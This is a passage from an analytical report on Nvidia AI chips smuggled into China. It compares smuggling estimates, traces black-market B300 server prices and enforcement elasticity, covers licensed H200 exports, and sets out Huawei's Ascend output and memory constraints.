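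The resale side gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The final estimate averages the draws from both sides, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. Averaging narrows the interval because a high draw from one side is often combined with a low draw from the other. This narrowing would be fully justified only if errors on the two sides were unrelated, but five sellers appear in both lists, and some of the Supermicro servers may be among the chips that the Financial Times traced. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the final interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

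### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

The CNAS report gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Its simulation covered smuggling through shell companies that buy small volumes from resellers and through cloud companies that buy large volumes and pass on part of them. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

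In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reused the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100e (median) | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
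| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's total is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47 percent higher in H100 equivalents, so much of the gap comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with 67 percent in the CNAS model, and it assumes more Blackwell chips in 2025 than ChinaTalk does. The Supermicro indictment and Financial Times reporting both support a large Blackwell share.

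ChinaTalk also mistakenly counted the 140,000 chips in 2024 as 140,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), though a third of them were A100s in the CNAS model. Using 103,000 H100e instead would cut its total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

The three estimates agree within their intervals, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because they share sources. ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS ranges for vendors and volumes. All three depend on the same handful of newspaper investigations. A $390 million fraud case in Singapore that CNAS cites appears to be two entries in Epoch AI's list, worth $250 million and $140 million. If vendors exaggerated their sales to reporters, all three estimates would be too high. New evidence would also move them together. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro news.

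Evidence from users would be a better check because none of the models relies on it. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports on one such source, procurement records. A random sample of Chinese data centres would be better still, but no foreign researcher can take one.

### The legal channel

Chip companies publish their sales, so analysts can count legal imports much more accurately than smuggled chips. ChinaTalk puts legal imports at about 460,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Almost half of that came from 1.5 million H20s.

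The return of the H200 could have raised this figure sharply. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Washington approved exports of 879,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to congressional data in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped".

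Beijing held up most of the deliveries. In July the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in August. The licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted buyers to keep most of the chips off the mainland (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

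By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has the same arithmetic performance as an H100, so this stock, which China could have had legally, is nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling through 2025. An earlier press report suggested that Beijing might admit fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training only, and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese processors.

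Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October before it stopped shipping them, Reuters reported. Nvidia didn't say whether the halt was permanent. At $25,000 per H100, the price implied by Epoch AI's case list, those sales would cover fewer than 100,000 chips. Counting all 879,000 licensed chips in China's total for 2026 therefore overstates it by roughly 800,000, though Beijing could quickly make up most of the difference by admitting the chips in Hong Kong.

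### China's total

ChinaTalk adds up China's compute by channel, mostly as of the end of 2025.

| Channel | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

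Chinese developers had access to about 14 percent of the world's stock of about 20 million H100 equivalents. Excluding rented chips, they had 1.8 million, or 9 percent.

In the table, smuggled chips make up 16 percent of the total when it includes rented compute, and 25 percent of what is inside China. Both shares are correct, but an author who quotes one has to say what it is a share of. Replacing the table's smuggling figure of 452,000 with Epoch AI's median of 660,000 raises the share inside China to a third, which is how Epoch AI arrives at "roughly a third."

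A second ChinaTalk article started from demand, estimating how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared notes only afterwards, so their match is a better check than the agreement among the smuggling estimates. But it tests only the total, which could be right even if smuggling were twice as large and rented compute smaller by the same amount.

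A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that gives another rough check. The speech put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, so if the speech used that measure, China had about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million in the table. If it used 8-bit arithmetic, the H100e total would be only half as large.

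The table overstates what is available for training. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burned out. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, which may make big clusters of them hard to maintain. One vendor told the New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time.

### Smuggling in 2026

None of the three estimates covers 2026. Epoch AI expected that the disruption of several large operations might reduce smuggling. More legal sales would also have reduced demand for smuggled chips, but Beijing blocked most of those sales. At the end of October, mainland sellers were still offering servers with Blackwell chips, which no licence covers, though at very high prices. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had entered China through intermediaries.

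If smuggling stopped at the end of 2025, the total would stay at about 660,000 H100e. If it continued at the 2025 pace of 480,000 a year, the total would reach roughly 1.1 million by the end of 2026. The evidence doesn't point strongly to any figure between those two, so it is safer to use the whole range in later estimates.

In November 2026 several outlets reported on a network linked to a woman named Alice Huang. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, the network helped move 240,000 controlled chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. The reported $7.5 billion covers chips or access to their computing power, and it is unclear how much physically reached China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026).

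Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 already assumes that about three quarters of all smuggling had not come to light. A newly discovered network from those years is part of that hidden share, so adding these 240,000 chips to the total would count them twice. The network also appears to overlap with Megaspeed, which is already on the list. The news does make the lowest estimates less plausible. If all 240,000 chips arrived, replacing the Megaspeed entry with them would bring the known cases to about 410,000 H100e, well above the bottom of the interval.

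### Misreading the count

Whether smuggling was larger than the legal H20 trade depends on whether it is measured in chips or H100e. By Epoch AI's median estimate, Chinese companies legally bought more than three times as many H20s through 2025 as the number of chips smuggled in, but the smuggled chips amounted to about three times as much H100e. The 879,000 licences cover products from two companies, so they can be converted into H100e only roughly.

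Estimating chip counts from the dollar values in court cases can go wrong in two ways. First, an indictment usually gives the value of what the defendants shipped or tried to ship, and the amount that prosecutors can place in China may be much smaller. In the Supermicro case, it was $510 million out of $2.5 billion. Second, the value may be based on either the manufacturer's price or the black-market price. One reported sale of about 2,000 chips was worth $50 million at the manufacturer's price and $103 million in China. Dividing $103 million by the manufacturer's price per chip gives over 4,000 chips, about twice the real number.

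To judge the controls from the count, we also need to estimate how many chips China would have bought without the controls. Companies asked for permission to ship 3.4 million chips to China in the six months to May 2026. Applicants may ask for more than they need, but if only a fifth of that was real demand, it would still be 680,000 chips. Smugglers brought in about 240,000 H100e per half year in 2025, on the median estimate. A small flow doesn't prove that the controls work, because demand for smuggled chips can also fall when China's access to chips gets easier. Smuggling grew when Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, and demand for smuggled chips seems to have fallen when it lifted the block in July.

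## Reading the black-market price

Anyone can learn the price of a smuggled server by asking a few traders in Shenzhen, so prices become public sooner than counts of smuggled chips. Prices also help show whether more money would bring in more chips, which no count can settle.

A price series is only useful if it follows one product. The best-documented product is a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Nvidia began shipping the B300, a Blackwell chip, in September 2025.

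### The B300 server since late 2025

A B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025. By the end of April 2026 it cost about 7 million, four industry sources told Pan, Mo and Chen of Reuters. By mid-2026 it cost more than 8 million, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

From November, the reported prices were in dollars. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gave $2.8 million on 9 November. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, gave up to $3.4 million on 26 November. A week later, 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, a Taiwanese account of the same market, gave $3 million. At 7 yuan to the dollar, these prices are roughly 20 to 24 million yuan. The lower figure is safer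 to use because $3.4 million was the most any seller asked.

The series is best kept in yuan because the press converts prices to dollars carelessly. The Tom's Hardware article converts 600,000 yuan to $82,000 in one paragraph and $67,000 in the next. A reader comparing the two dollar figures would wrongly infer an 18 percent fall in price.

Sources also differ on what the server costs in the United States. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried the Reuters report, gives about $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 for April 2026. Tom's Hardware gives nearly $400,000 for Nvidia's own version, the DGX B300. Ferreira's headline puts the Chinese price at five to six times the US one, which implies a US price of $570,000 to $680,000. Differences in memory and storage may explain some of the spread, as may rising component prices.

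| Date | Price in China (million yuan) | US price (million yuan, at 7 to the dollar) | Price premium | Premium as a share of the Chinese price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 | 3.5 | 14% | 12% |
| April 2026 | 7 | 3.85 | 82% | 45% |
| Mid-2026 | 8 | 2.8–3.85 | 108–186% | 52–65% |
| November 2026 | 20 | 3.85–4.8 | 320–420% | 76–81% |

The last two columns are easy to mix up. The price premium is the gap between the Chinese and US prices divided by the US price, so it can exceed 100 percent. Calculating the enforcement elasticity requires the gap divided by the Chinese price, which is always below 100 percent.

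### What the premium implies about enforcement

If smugglers compete and can always bring in more, the whole gap between the Chinese and the US price is enforcement cost. Multiplying its share of the Chinese price by the demand elasticity gives the enforcement elasticity. With a demand elasticity of −0.5, the figure that economists often use for drugs, the calculation for late 2025 is

−0.5 × (4 − 3.5)/4 = −0.0625

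so a 10 percent rise in enforcement cost would have cut purchases by about 0.6 percent. The same rise would have cut them by 2.3 percent in April 2026 and by about 4 percent in November.

Those results may not mean that enforcement became more effective, because 10 percent of the enforcement cost was 50,000 yuan per server in late 2025 and about 1.6 million in November. Each extra yuan of enforcement cost also reduces purchases less when servers are expensive. Every 100,000 yuan that agents add to a smuggler's costs cuts purchases by 1.25 percent when a server costs 4 million yuan, but by only 0.25 percent when it costs 20 million.

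The late-2025 figure is also sensitive to the prices used, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. With a US price of $400,000 instead of $500,000, the enforcement share would be 30 percent and the fall in purchases 1.5 percent. China's 13 percent value added tax could lower the estimate. If the Chinese quotes include the tax, a server that costs 3.5 million yuan abroad would cost almost 4 million in China even if smuggling cost nothing. The November estimate barely depends on the US price, since any price from $400,000 to $680,000 leaves the gap at 76 to 86 percent of the Chinese price.

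The enforcement share also puts a ceiling on the fraction of shipments smugglers can be losing. Suppose lost servers were a smuggler's only extra cost. If agents seized 12 percent of servers, the smuggler would have to buy 1/0.88 servers for each one delivered, and the price would settle 14 percent above the US price, which was the premium in late 2025. Smugglers have other costs too, so they were probably losing well under one server in eight then. This estimate is a useful check on official claims about seizures because it doesn't rely on the agencies' own data.

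Nobody has measured the demand elasticity for smuggled chips. At −1.5, all the effects would be three times as large, or 1.9 percent in late 2025 and about 12 percent in November. The calculation also leaves out the drawbacks of owning a smuggled server. The Reuters sources said that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions, and Nvidia doesn't repair smuggled servers. Both make a smuggled server worth less to its buyer, which lowers both purchases and the price. The premium can therefore be small even when enforcement deters some of the biggest companies.

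### The H20 episode

The formula assumes that smugglers can bring in more chips at the same cost per chip. One way to test this is to look for a time when Chinese demand for smuggled chips rose suddenly for reasons that had little to do with the smugglers. If smugglers could expand at that cost, the quantity would have risen while the premium stayed roughly the same. If they couldn't, only the premium would have risen.

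The US licence rule for the H20 in April 2025 came close to such a test. It took the chip off the legal market after Chinese companies had spent almost $18 billion on it since its launch in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) estimated 2024 sales at $12 billion.

In May, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025), several Chinese distributors began selling the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, to companies that supply data centres. DIGITIMES put the price of an eight-chip machine at 3 to 3.5 million yuan, about 50 percent above the standard price. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, and the earlier cases it lists include sales at about 1.3 and 2.1 times. So the premium was not visibly higher than before, although buyers had lost their main legal supply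 and smuggling had grown. That fits a market in which smugglers could expand supply. A 50 percent premium is a third of the Chinese price, which gives an enforcement elasticity of about −0.17.

The amount smuggled was also large compared with what the rule removed. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion of smuggled chips traced by the Financial Times amounted to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Legal H20 imports had totaled around 220,000 H100e over a little more than a year, or about 50,000 a quarter. In arithmetic performance, three months of smuggling roughly matched a quarter of legal H20 imports, at a fraction of the cost. But some of the smuggled chips would have come in without the rule, so they can't all count as a response to it. H100e also understates how useful the H20 was for serving users.

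Even with better reporting, the test could not have compared the B200's price with an earlier one, because the chip had only just reached the Chinese market. The test also can't rule out that smugglers found Blackwell chips easier to get that spring simply because Nvidia was making more of them.

Demand for smuggled chips seemed to ease after Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI considers it unclear whether smuggling recovered. Supply still seemed plentiful a few months later, because buyers paid little more for the B300 than US customers did, even though they had no legal way to buy it and few good legal alternatives.

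### The 2026 crackdown

Washington tightened enforcement at the end of 2025, and in March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations, which closed re-export routes that traders had relied on. The Next Web (2026) said the price rose to 7 million yuan because of the arrest, tighter enforcement and strong demand from Chinese AI companies. Prices had been climbing since the start of the year, but the Reuters sources said they rose sharply once the crackdown began to affect the grey market.

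The price of a B300 server kept rising, from 7 million yuan in April to more than 8 million by the middle of the year and about 20 million in November. Smuggling capacity apparently failed to keep up with demand for at least seven months. If the crackdown had only made smuggling riskier, the price should have jumped to a new level and stayed there. If other smugglers had made up the lost supply, it should have come back down, as the price of methamphetamine did in 1995.

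Unless traders saw it coming, the US remote-access rule explains only a small part of the climb from 8 million yuan to the November price. Commerce announced the rule on 16 November, a week after Downing had reported $2.8 million, and later quotes were 7 to 21 percent higher. Before the announcement, Nvidia had already begun to limit rentals by requiring overseas partners to find at least 51 percent of their business outside China.

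Most of November's premium is probably scarcity rent. The gap between the Chinese and US prices was about 16 million yuan per server, or 2 million per chip. For enforcement cost alone to explain that gap, smugglers would have to lose four servers in five, or charge about 2 million yuan per chip for the risk, almost 300 times the $1,000 that the smuggler in the earlier example charged.

A more cautious calculation also leaves a large rent. Even if the entire mid-2026 premium of about 4 million yuan was enforcement cost and that cost then doubled, the higher cost would explain only half of the gap in November. Part of that premium was probably rent already.

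The market outside China also suggests that smugglers could not easily bring in more chips. After the remote-access rule, sellers offered thousands of B300s that they had meant for data centres renting to Chinese companies, according to CNBC reporting cited in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Buyers in Shenzhen, meanwhile, faced a price five times as high. If smugglers could have moved more of those chips at a reasonable cost, the price gap should have drawn them into China. It may still do so, because the latest quotes came only two weeks after the rule took effect.

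If the premium is mostly rent, the 4 percent figure for November is too high, and agents would have to close another route to reduce purchases by much.

### Older chips and rental rates

The B300 wasn't the only product that became dearer. Tom's Hardware gives these prices from the Financial Times for late 2025 or early 2026 and for mid-2026:

| Product | Earlier price (yuan) | Mid-2026 price (yuan) | Increase |
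|---|---|---|---|
| Server with A100 chips, launched in 2020 | 200,000 | up to 600,000 | up to 200% |
| RTX 6000 Pro workstation card | 50,000 | up to 130,000 | up to 160% |
| DGX B300 server | about 4 million | over 8 million | about 100% |

Many of the A100 servers had been in China for years, so tougher enforcement in 2026 could not have raised the cost of smuggling them. Their owners gained because the alternatives had become expensive or hard to find. If the B300 had only become more expensive, A100 prices would probably have roughly doubled along with it. They may have tripled because some buyers couldn't get a B300 at all. 方 reported that resellers in Shenzhen had run out of B300 servers by early December and that customers who needed a machine immediately had to take an H200, H100 or A100.

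That shortage also casts doubt on the November price, because a price quoted for a server the seller doesn't have isn't a sale price. Rental rates offer a check, because they cover many smaller transactions and measure what the computing is worth to its users.

In April a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, so a buyer who paid 7 million yuan would need about three years of rent to recover the price. The Financial Times found that by mid-2026 rates in China matched or exceeded those in the United States. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that in late November a single B300 chip rented for $7.19 an hour on the index of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up. An eight-chip server running all month would earn about $42,000, or 294,000 yuan, at that rate. Before electricity costs, a US buyer who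 paid $550,000 for a server would recover the price in about 13 months, while a Chinese buyer who paid 20 million yuan would need more than five and a half years. Even at twice that rent, the Chinese buyer would need almost three years.

Few companies would buy on those terms unless they expected rents to rise steeply or needed the chips in their own building, so the November quotes probably drew a few desperate buyers or none. The quotes are good evidence that new servers were scarce, but weak evidence of what Chinese developers paid for compute in general. Multiplying China's whole compute bill by five would badly overstate it.

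Rents also show the effect of the remote-access rule most clearly. From mid-November the cost of renting a B300 in China rose by nearly 10 percent, according to 方, while the Liquid Compute index fell by 7 percent from the end of October. The chip does the same work in China and the US, so a worldwide surge in demand can't explain why the two rates moved apart. But the gap overstates how much worse off Chinese users became, because the rule also pushed US rents down, as data centres in Asia that had served Chinese customers tried to sell their spare capacity to American ones.

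### Why the price does not give the elasticity

The price series alone isn't enough to work out the demand elasticity, because a price can rise when supply shrinks or when demand grows. Suppose the elasticity is −0.5 and the price of a server doubles from 4 to 8 million yuan. Purchases fall by 29 percent if demand hasn't changed, but rise by 41 percent if buyers now want twice as many servers at any given price.

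Several things besides US enforcement pushed the price up in 2026. Demand for AI services grew very fast. The Reuters report cites an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that usage of the Chinese models of MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba rose by as much as six or seven times between December and February or March, measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Compute needs rose by less if the developers made their models more efficient, but demand very likely still rose a lot. Demand also grew worldwide. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a shortage of rental chips, and the Liquid Compute index rose 70 percent in the year to the end of October 2026.

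Memory also became more expensive. In *サーバ価格高騰のサバイバル・ガイド*, a guide for companies from the research firm Gartner, Aoyama (2026) describes a sudden rise of more than 50 percent in server prices. Akash Network, a seller of computing capacity, relays a forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise another 13 to 18 percent in the third quarter. Higher memory costs raise legal prices too, so the US price of the B300 server should include them. That price rose by about 350,000 yuan between late 2025 and April, while the Chinese price rose by 3 million. Memory therefore explains little of the Chinese increase in those months. It can still raise the price of older hardware, because owners can charge more when replacements cost more.

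Beijing's restrictions, like Washington's, pushed buyers towards smuggled servers. Uncertainty over H200 imports drove some to the B300. Another alternative, renting compute abroad, became harder in November. Garcia Herrero (2026) notes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the new rule's threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre that serves Chinese companies. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia of a temporary halt to shipments. Losing either alternative raises demand for smuggled servers even if smuggling itself hasn't changed.

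Ignoring growth in demand makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Suppose that Chinese buyers took 1,000 smuggled servers in a quarter when the price was 4 million yuan and 700 when it was 8 million. The elasticity would appear to be about −0.5. But if demand had meanwhile grown by 40 percent, buyers would have taken 1,400 at the old price, so the higher price would have halved their purchases. The true elasticity would be −1, and enforcement would be about twice as effective as it looked.

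### The quantities that would settle it

To measure the elasticity, an analyst needs monthly sales of one product and the prices buyers paid, from a period when smuggling became harder for reasons unrelated to Chinese demand. The March 2026 prosecution is a good candidate because investigators chose its timing. If the Supermicro case goes to trial, invoices could show how many servers moved each month and what the front company paid. The analyst would still need counts from other sellers, because growth in their sales could offset a fall in this channel.

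Chinese procurement records include dates and contracts. C4ADS (2026), a US research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. That is about $30,000 a chip, but the chips were part of larger contracts, and 56 is too small a sample to show how purchases respond to price. Repeating the search for 2026 and recording each chip's model would be more useful, although universities may react to prices differently from AI companies.

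Epoch AI's quarterly smuggling figures can't be used to calculate an elasticity, because the result would partly reproduce Epoch's assumptions. Epoch spread its 2024 total across the quarters according to Nvidia's H100 production, and spread its 2025 total using assumptions about the months before, during and after the H20 restriction. Sales in Shenzhen can also mislead, because some buyers may come from other countries. One vendor there told a reporter that Russians and Iranians also buy from him.

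Without good quantities, even a rough idea of whether smuggling grew or shrank helps to interpret a premium:

| Price premium | Smuggled quantity | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Large or growing | Leakage is plentiful, and the control adds little to the cost of a chip |
| Small | Small or falling | Buyers have good alternatives, or fear of sanctions keeps them away |
| Large | Growing | Demand has jumped, and smugglers meet part of it |
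| Large | Falling | The control binds, meaning that it holds purchases below what buyers would choose at the legal price plus ordinary smuggling costs |

Late 2025 belongs in the first row because the premium was small and smuggling was higher in 2025 than in 2024. Rents had already given a sign of plentiful leakage. In 2024 Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to a Financial Times report cited by GZERO Media. Smuggling can't make a chip cheaper in China than in the United States, so the discount also reflects something else, perhaps lower running costs or too many data centres for the customers available. Neither a low price nor a high one therefore proves how well a control works.

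November 2026 belongs in one of the last two rows, and it is unclear which. The empty shelves in Shenzhen and the disrupted routes suggest that smuggling fell. But AI use has grown, so smuggling could have held steady or increased and still left buyers short. In either case, the premium depends partly on China's own import policy. If Beijing let in the roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, and the price of a B300 server then dropped by millions of yuan, the drop would measure how much of the premium came from that policy.

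## Allowing for substitutes

A Chinese developer that can't get a B300 has other ways to get its computing done. It can rent the same chip in Malaysia, buy an Ascend chip from Huawei, or keep old hardware running for longer. The control costs the developer only the difference between the chip it wanted and the best alternative it can find. For China as a whole,

compute lost = compute kept out − extra compute from substitutes

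Only substitute chips that would not have been made without the controls offset China's loss of compute. Huawei would make AI chips even if Nvidia could sell freely in China, so subtracting Huawei's whole output from the loss overstates how much of it China has replaced.

Substitutes also change how to read a demand elasticity. Suppose the elasticity for smuggled chips is −0.5 in the first months of a control and −1.5 a few years later, once buyers have found alternatives. If the price rises by 80 percent, purchases of smuggled chips fall by 25 percent at first and by 59 percent eventually. Counting only smuggled chips would make the control look more effective over time, even though buyers' total loss of compute may have shrunk.

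Substitution usually grows with time because some alternatives take longer to arrange. A developer can move a job to a rented cluster within weeks. Rewriting its software for another company's chips takes months, and building a memory factory takes years. But the leader's chips also improve during those years, so a substitute can improve every year and still fall further behind.

### Huawei's output in 2026

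Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together they equal about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia will sell about four times as many chips, but they amount to 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output in H100e is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, the share is only 6 percent.

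The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei's output is equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or 1 to 2 percent of US output, according to Feith's June 2026 testimony. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at roughly 260,000 B300s. Both estimates leave Huawei's output very small next to Nvidia's.

Memory limits Huawei's output more than processors do. An AI chip spends much of its time fetching numbers, and leading chips fetch them from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of each other beside the processor. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had barely begun to produce HBM at the start of 2026. Epoch AI works out how many chips each source of memory could support:

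| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory with lower bandwidth | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column uses Epoch AI's finding that a 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, which leaves about 0.8 H100e for each 910C. Chips that need foreign memory account for about 380,000 H100e of the total. Most of that memory came from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year.

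The 950PR helps Huawei partly get around the shortage. It has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, which matters less when a chip is processing a user's prompt (prefill) than when it is writing the answer piece by piece (decode). Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each number the chip fetches. In decode, the chip has to reread the model's parameters for every new piece of the answer, so slow memory leaves the processor idle. Huawei can therefore use the 950PR for prefill and save its HBM for the 950DT.

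A forecast from the previous year shows how much this workaround added. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) predicted that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, and concluded that Huawei couldn't make even a million without more foreign memory. The forecast for Chinese HBM was about right, as Epoch AI now estimates there is enough for 240,000 chips. But the report dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and half of this year's Ascends use it. Forecasts of bottlenecks often go wrong because engineers redesign the product to work without the missing part.

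### How far more memory would take Huawei

Smuggling more HBM would help Huawei but would not make it competitive with Nvidia. Epoch AI tests an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11 percent of Nvidia's expected output that year.

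The gains from expanding Chinese memory production are similarly limited. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028, CXMT's expansion cuts Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times, but better chips raise its advantage in compute per gigabyte to 9 times, so it still produces about 100 times as much.

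Huawei can't easily improve its processors, because US and allied controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Its manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, mostly by putting more silicon into each package. Its first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, is the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Stacking processor layers could get round the density limit, but Huawei doesn't plan to do this with Ascend chips until 2030.

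The memory forecast is less certain for later years. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, up to twenty times this year's output, if Chinese HBM production grows very fast. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

These ratios exaggerate Huawei's weakness in serving users. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

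### Software and waiting times

Huawei's 910C has about 80 percent of an H100's arithmetic performance on paper, but in practice it performs about 60 percent as well, according to DeepSeek researchers cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The most demanding AI developers have used Nvidia's software, CUDA, for years and found the places where chips sit idle. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. Software can affect performance more than hardware does. Epoch AI gives the example of an Nvidia server rack that produced almost five times as much text per chip with one serving program as with another.

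Weak software causes the most trouble in training, because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a single run and went back to Nvidia. Ascend chips have done better at serving users. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode.

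Huawei also connects more chips together than Nvidia does, to make up for its chips being weaker. It planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Nvidia's 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed at the same time, but data in Huawei's larger system may have to pass through several shared and congested links. Huawei doesn't publish the measurements that would show how much this slows the system.

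The wait for a chip may matter as much as its quality. Kok, Yew and Ng report in *Jensen Huang is back* (2026) that SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

The black-market price of Nvidia servers supports this. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000. At that price, the 54 chips needed to match the arithmetic speed of an eight-chip B300 server would cost about $1.1 million, or 7.6 million yuan. Matching its memory bandwidth would take only 16. A buyer who could get 54 Ascends immediately and run them efficiently would have little reason to pay the 20 million yuan that sellers quoted for the Nvidia server in November. This comparison leaves out electricity and networking, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Either Ascends were too hard to get, or buyers thought they were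 much worse than their specifications suggest.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, renting was the closest substitute for a banned chip, because it gave Chinese developers the same chip. It was also legal, because BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company's own subsidiary abroad did need a licence to receive advanced chips, as BIS clarified in mid-2026 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026), so Chinese companies rented from other firms. For example, Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted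 firms* (Tan, 2026).

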